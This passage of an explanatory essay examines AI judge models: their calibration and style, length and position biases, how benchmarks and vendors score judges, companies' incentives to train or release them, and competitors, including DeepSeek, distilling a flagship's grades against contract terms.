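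Calibration is easier to add later, since a correction applied outside the model can achieve much of what training does. A company can fit a correction for each kind of task it grades every day, but its customers bring tasks it has never seen, and corrections often fail to carry over to new tasks. The option of correcting a judge later therefore weakens the case for training a private grader to be calibrated more than it weakens the case for training a public flagship to be.

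Style bias is harder to correct from outside the model. In Soumik's tests, the judges' style bias, mostly towards formatted text over plain prose, measured between 0.10 and 0.76, while position bias was at most 0.04. Length bias varied between judges, with Llama and both Gemini models favoring longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 favoring shorter ones and GPT-4o nearly neutral. A company that trains its next model on such a judge's scores would pass the judge's biases on to that model. This is a better reason to train against bias than the cost of asking a judge twice.

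### What earns a company credit

Popular judge benchmarks such as RewardBench and JudgeBench count correct verdicts. A judge that states 51% confidence in every correct verdict gets the same score as one that states 99%. Companies give their customers similar measures. Google Cloud's *Evaluate a judge model* compares the judge's ratings with correct ones using a balanced F1 score, which combines the share of a category's items that the judge finds with the share of items it puts in that category that belong there. A customer who followed the example would not learn whether the judge's confidence matched its accuracy.

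A company that spends on calibration gets little public credit for it, but it might get calibration as a by-product of pursuing a higher benchmark score. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the judges trained on the Brier reward were also the most accurate. If calibration training lowered accuracy, the lack of credit would be a decisive reason not to invest in it.

Companies have even less commercial reason to train a judge to report how much people disagree. The cost of the data is manageable. Companies can train on one vote per pair, and a test set of 1,000 pairs with 25 votes each would take about 830 hours of work at two minutes per vote. Choosing whose votes to collect is harder, because any choice would attract criticism on questions about religion or politics. Companies also make this choice when they train a judge to give only a verdict, but it is less visible.

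A company could let the user specify the population, but it would then need votes from every population that users might name. It is also unclear how many customers want this. Netflix had its own experts decide what makes a good explanation and then adjusted the judge to match people trained on that standard. A judge that reported how the public would divide would not have given Netflix the single consistent standard it wanted.

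### A good judge also helps competitors

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek used Claude as a reward model for reinforcement learning by having it grade answers against rubrics. Anthropic does not say which DeepSeek model these grades helped train.

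This is direct evidence that a competitor may want a flagship's judgments, but it involves few exchanges. Anthropic counted over 150,000 from DeepSeek, about 1% of the total for the three companies. If all of them had been grades, they would have been enough for nearly 600 training updates with 256 scores each. Anthropic lists two other purposes for DeepSeek's exchanges, so fewer were grades. It doesn't mention grading in its accounts of the other two companies, which mainly wanted coding and agent skills.

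Contracts already forbid some of this use. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement bars customers from using output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's, "except for a Permitted Exception". Customers own the output, which the agreement treats as what they receive from the service. That includes grades, so the ban appears to cover a competitor that trains on them, although neither the agreement nor OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, mentions grades. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contain a similar ban for individual users.

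The ban does not apply to customers whose models don't compete with OpenAI's, so they may train on the grades. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) also made an exception for some AI development. Anthropic's accusation doesn't show how much such terms prohibit. The accounts were fraudulent and Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies would have broken its rules whatever they asked Claude to do.

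Misuse of a judge is also hard to detect. Anthropic looks for huge volumes of repetitive prompts aimed at one narrow ability, but legitimate grading produces the same pattern. For example, Netflix's judge handles more texts in a week than the total number of exchanges Anthropic counted from DeepSeek. Anthropic can still look for coordinated accounts and shared payment methods. Hiding a model's reasoning makes the model harder to imitate, but it would not help much with a judge, because a score is useful as a reward without any explanation.

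Fear of helping competitors is still a weak reason to withhold good judging. The same companies release models that write excellent code because customers pay for it, even though competitors want that ability more. The fear might lead a company to restrict what the judge returns, since a calibrated probability is more informative than a verdict. Most companies already withhold token probabilities from customers in at least some configurations. But a model that writes its probability as text gives the same number to customers and competitors.

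### Private use, release and documentation

A company can benefit from a good judge without releasing it. For its own training, it can keep a separate grader, read confidence from the model's internal state, and fit a correction for each task. It has strong reasons to make the judge accurate and resistant to bias from length and style, because the next model can inherit those errors. It has less reason to make the judge calibrated, since some training algorithms ignore the overall level of a judge's scores.

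Whether the public benefits from a company's work on judging may depend mostly on engineering. If one network both answers and judges, as in the training of DeepSeek-V4's specialists, the judging skill can reach the released model without the company deciding to release it, and removing it would take extra work. If the company uses a separate grader, improvements to it stay inside the company.

A company can release a good judge without explaining how it trained it. Describing the reward and the data could help competitors build their own, and customers don't need that information. They need to know how often the judge is wrong, how well its stated probabilities match the results, and whether its verdicts change when the answers are shown in a different order. A company could publish all of that and keep its training method secret, but it has less reason to publish the figures if they are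 poor, as GPT-5.4's were in Hsiao's test of calibration.
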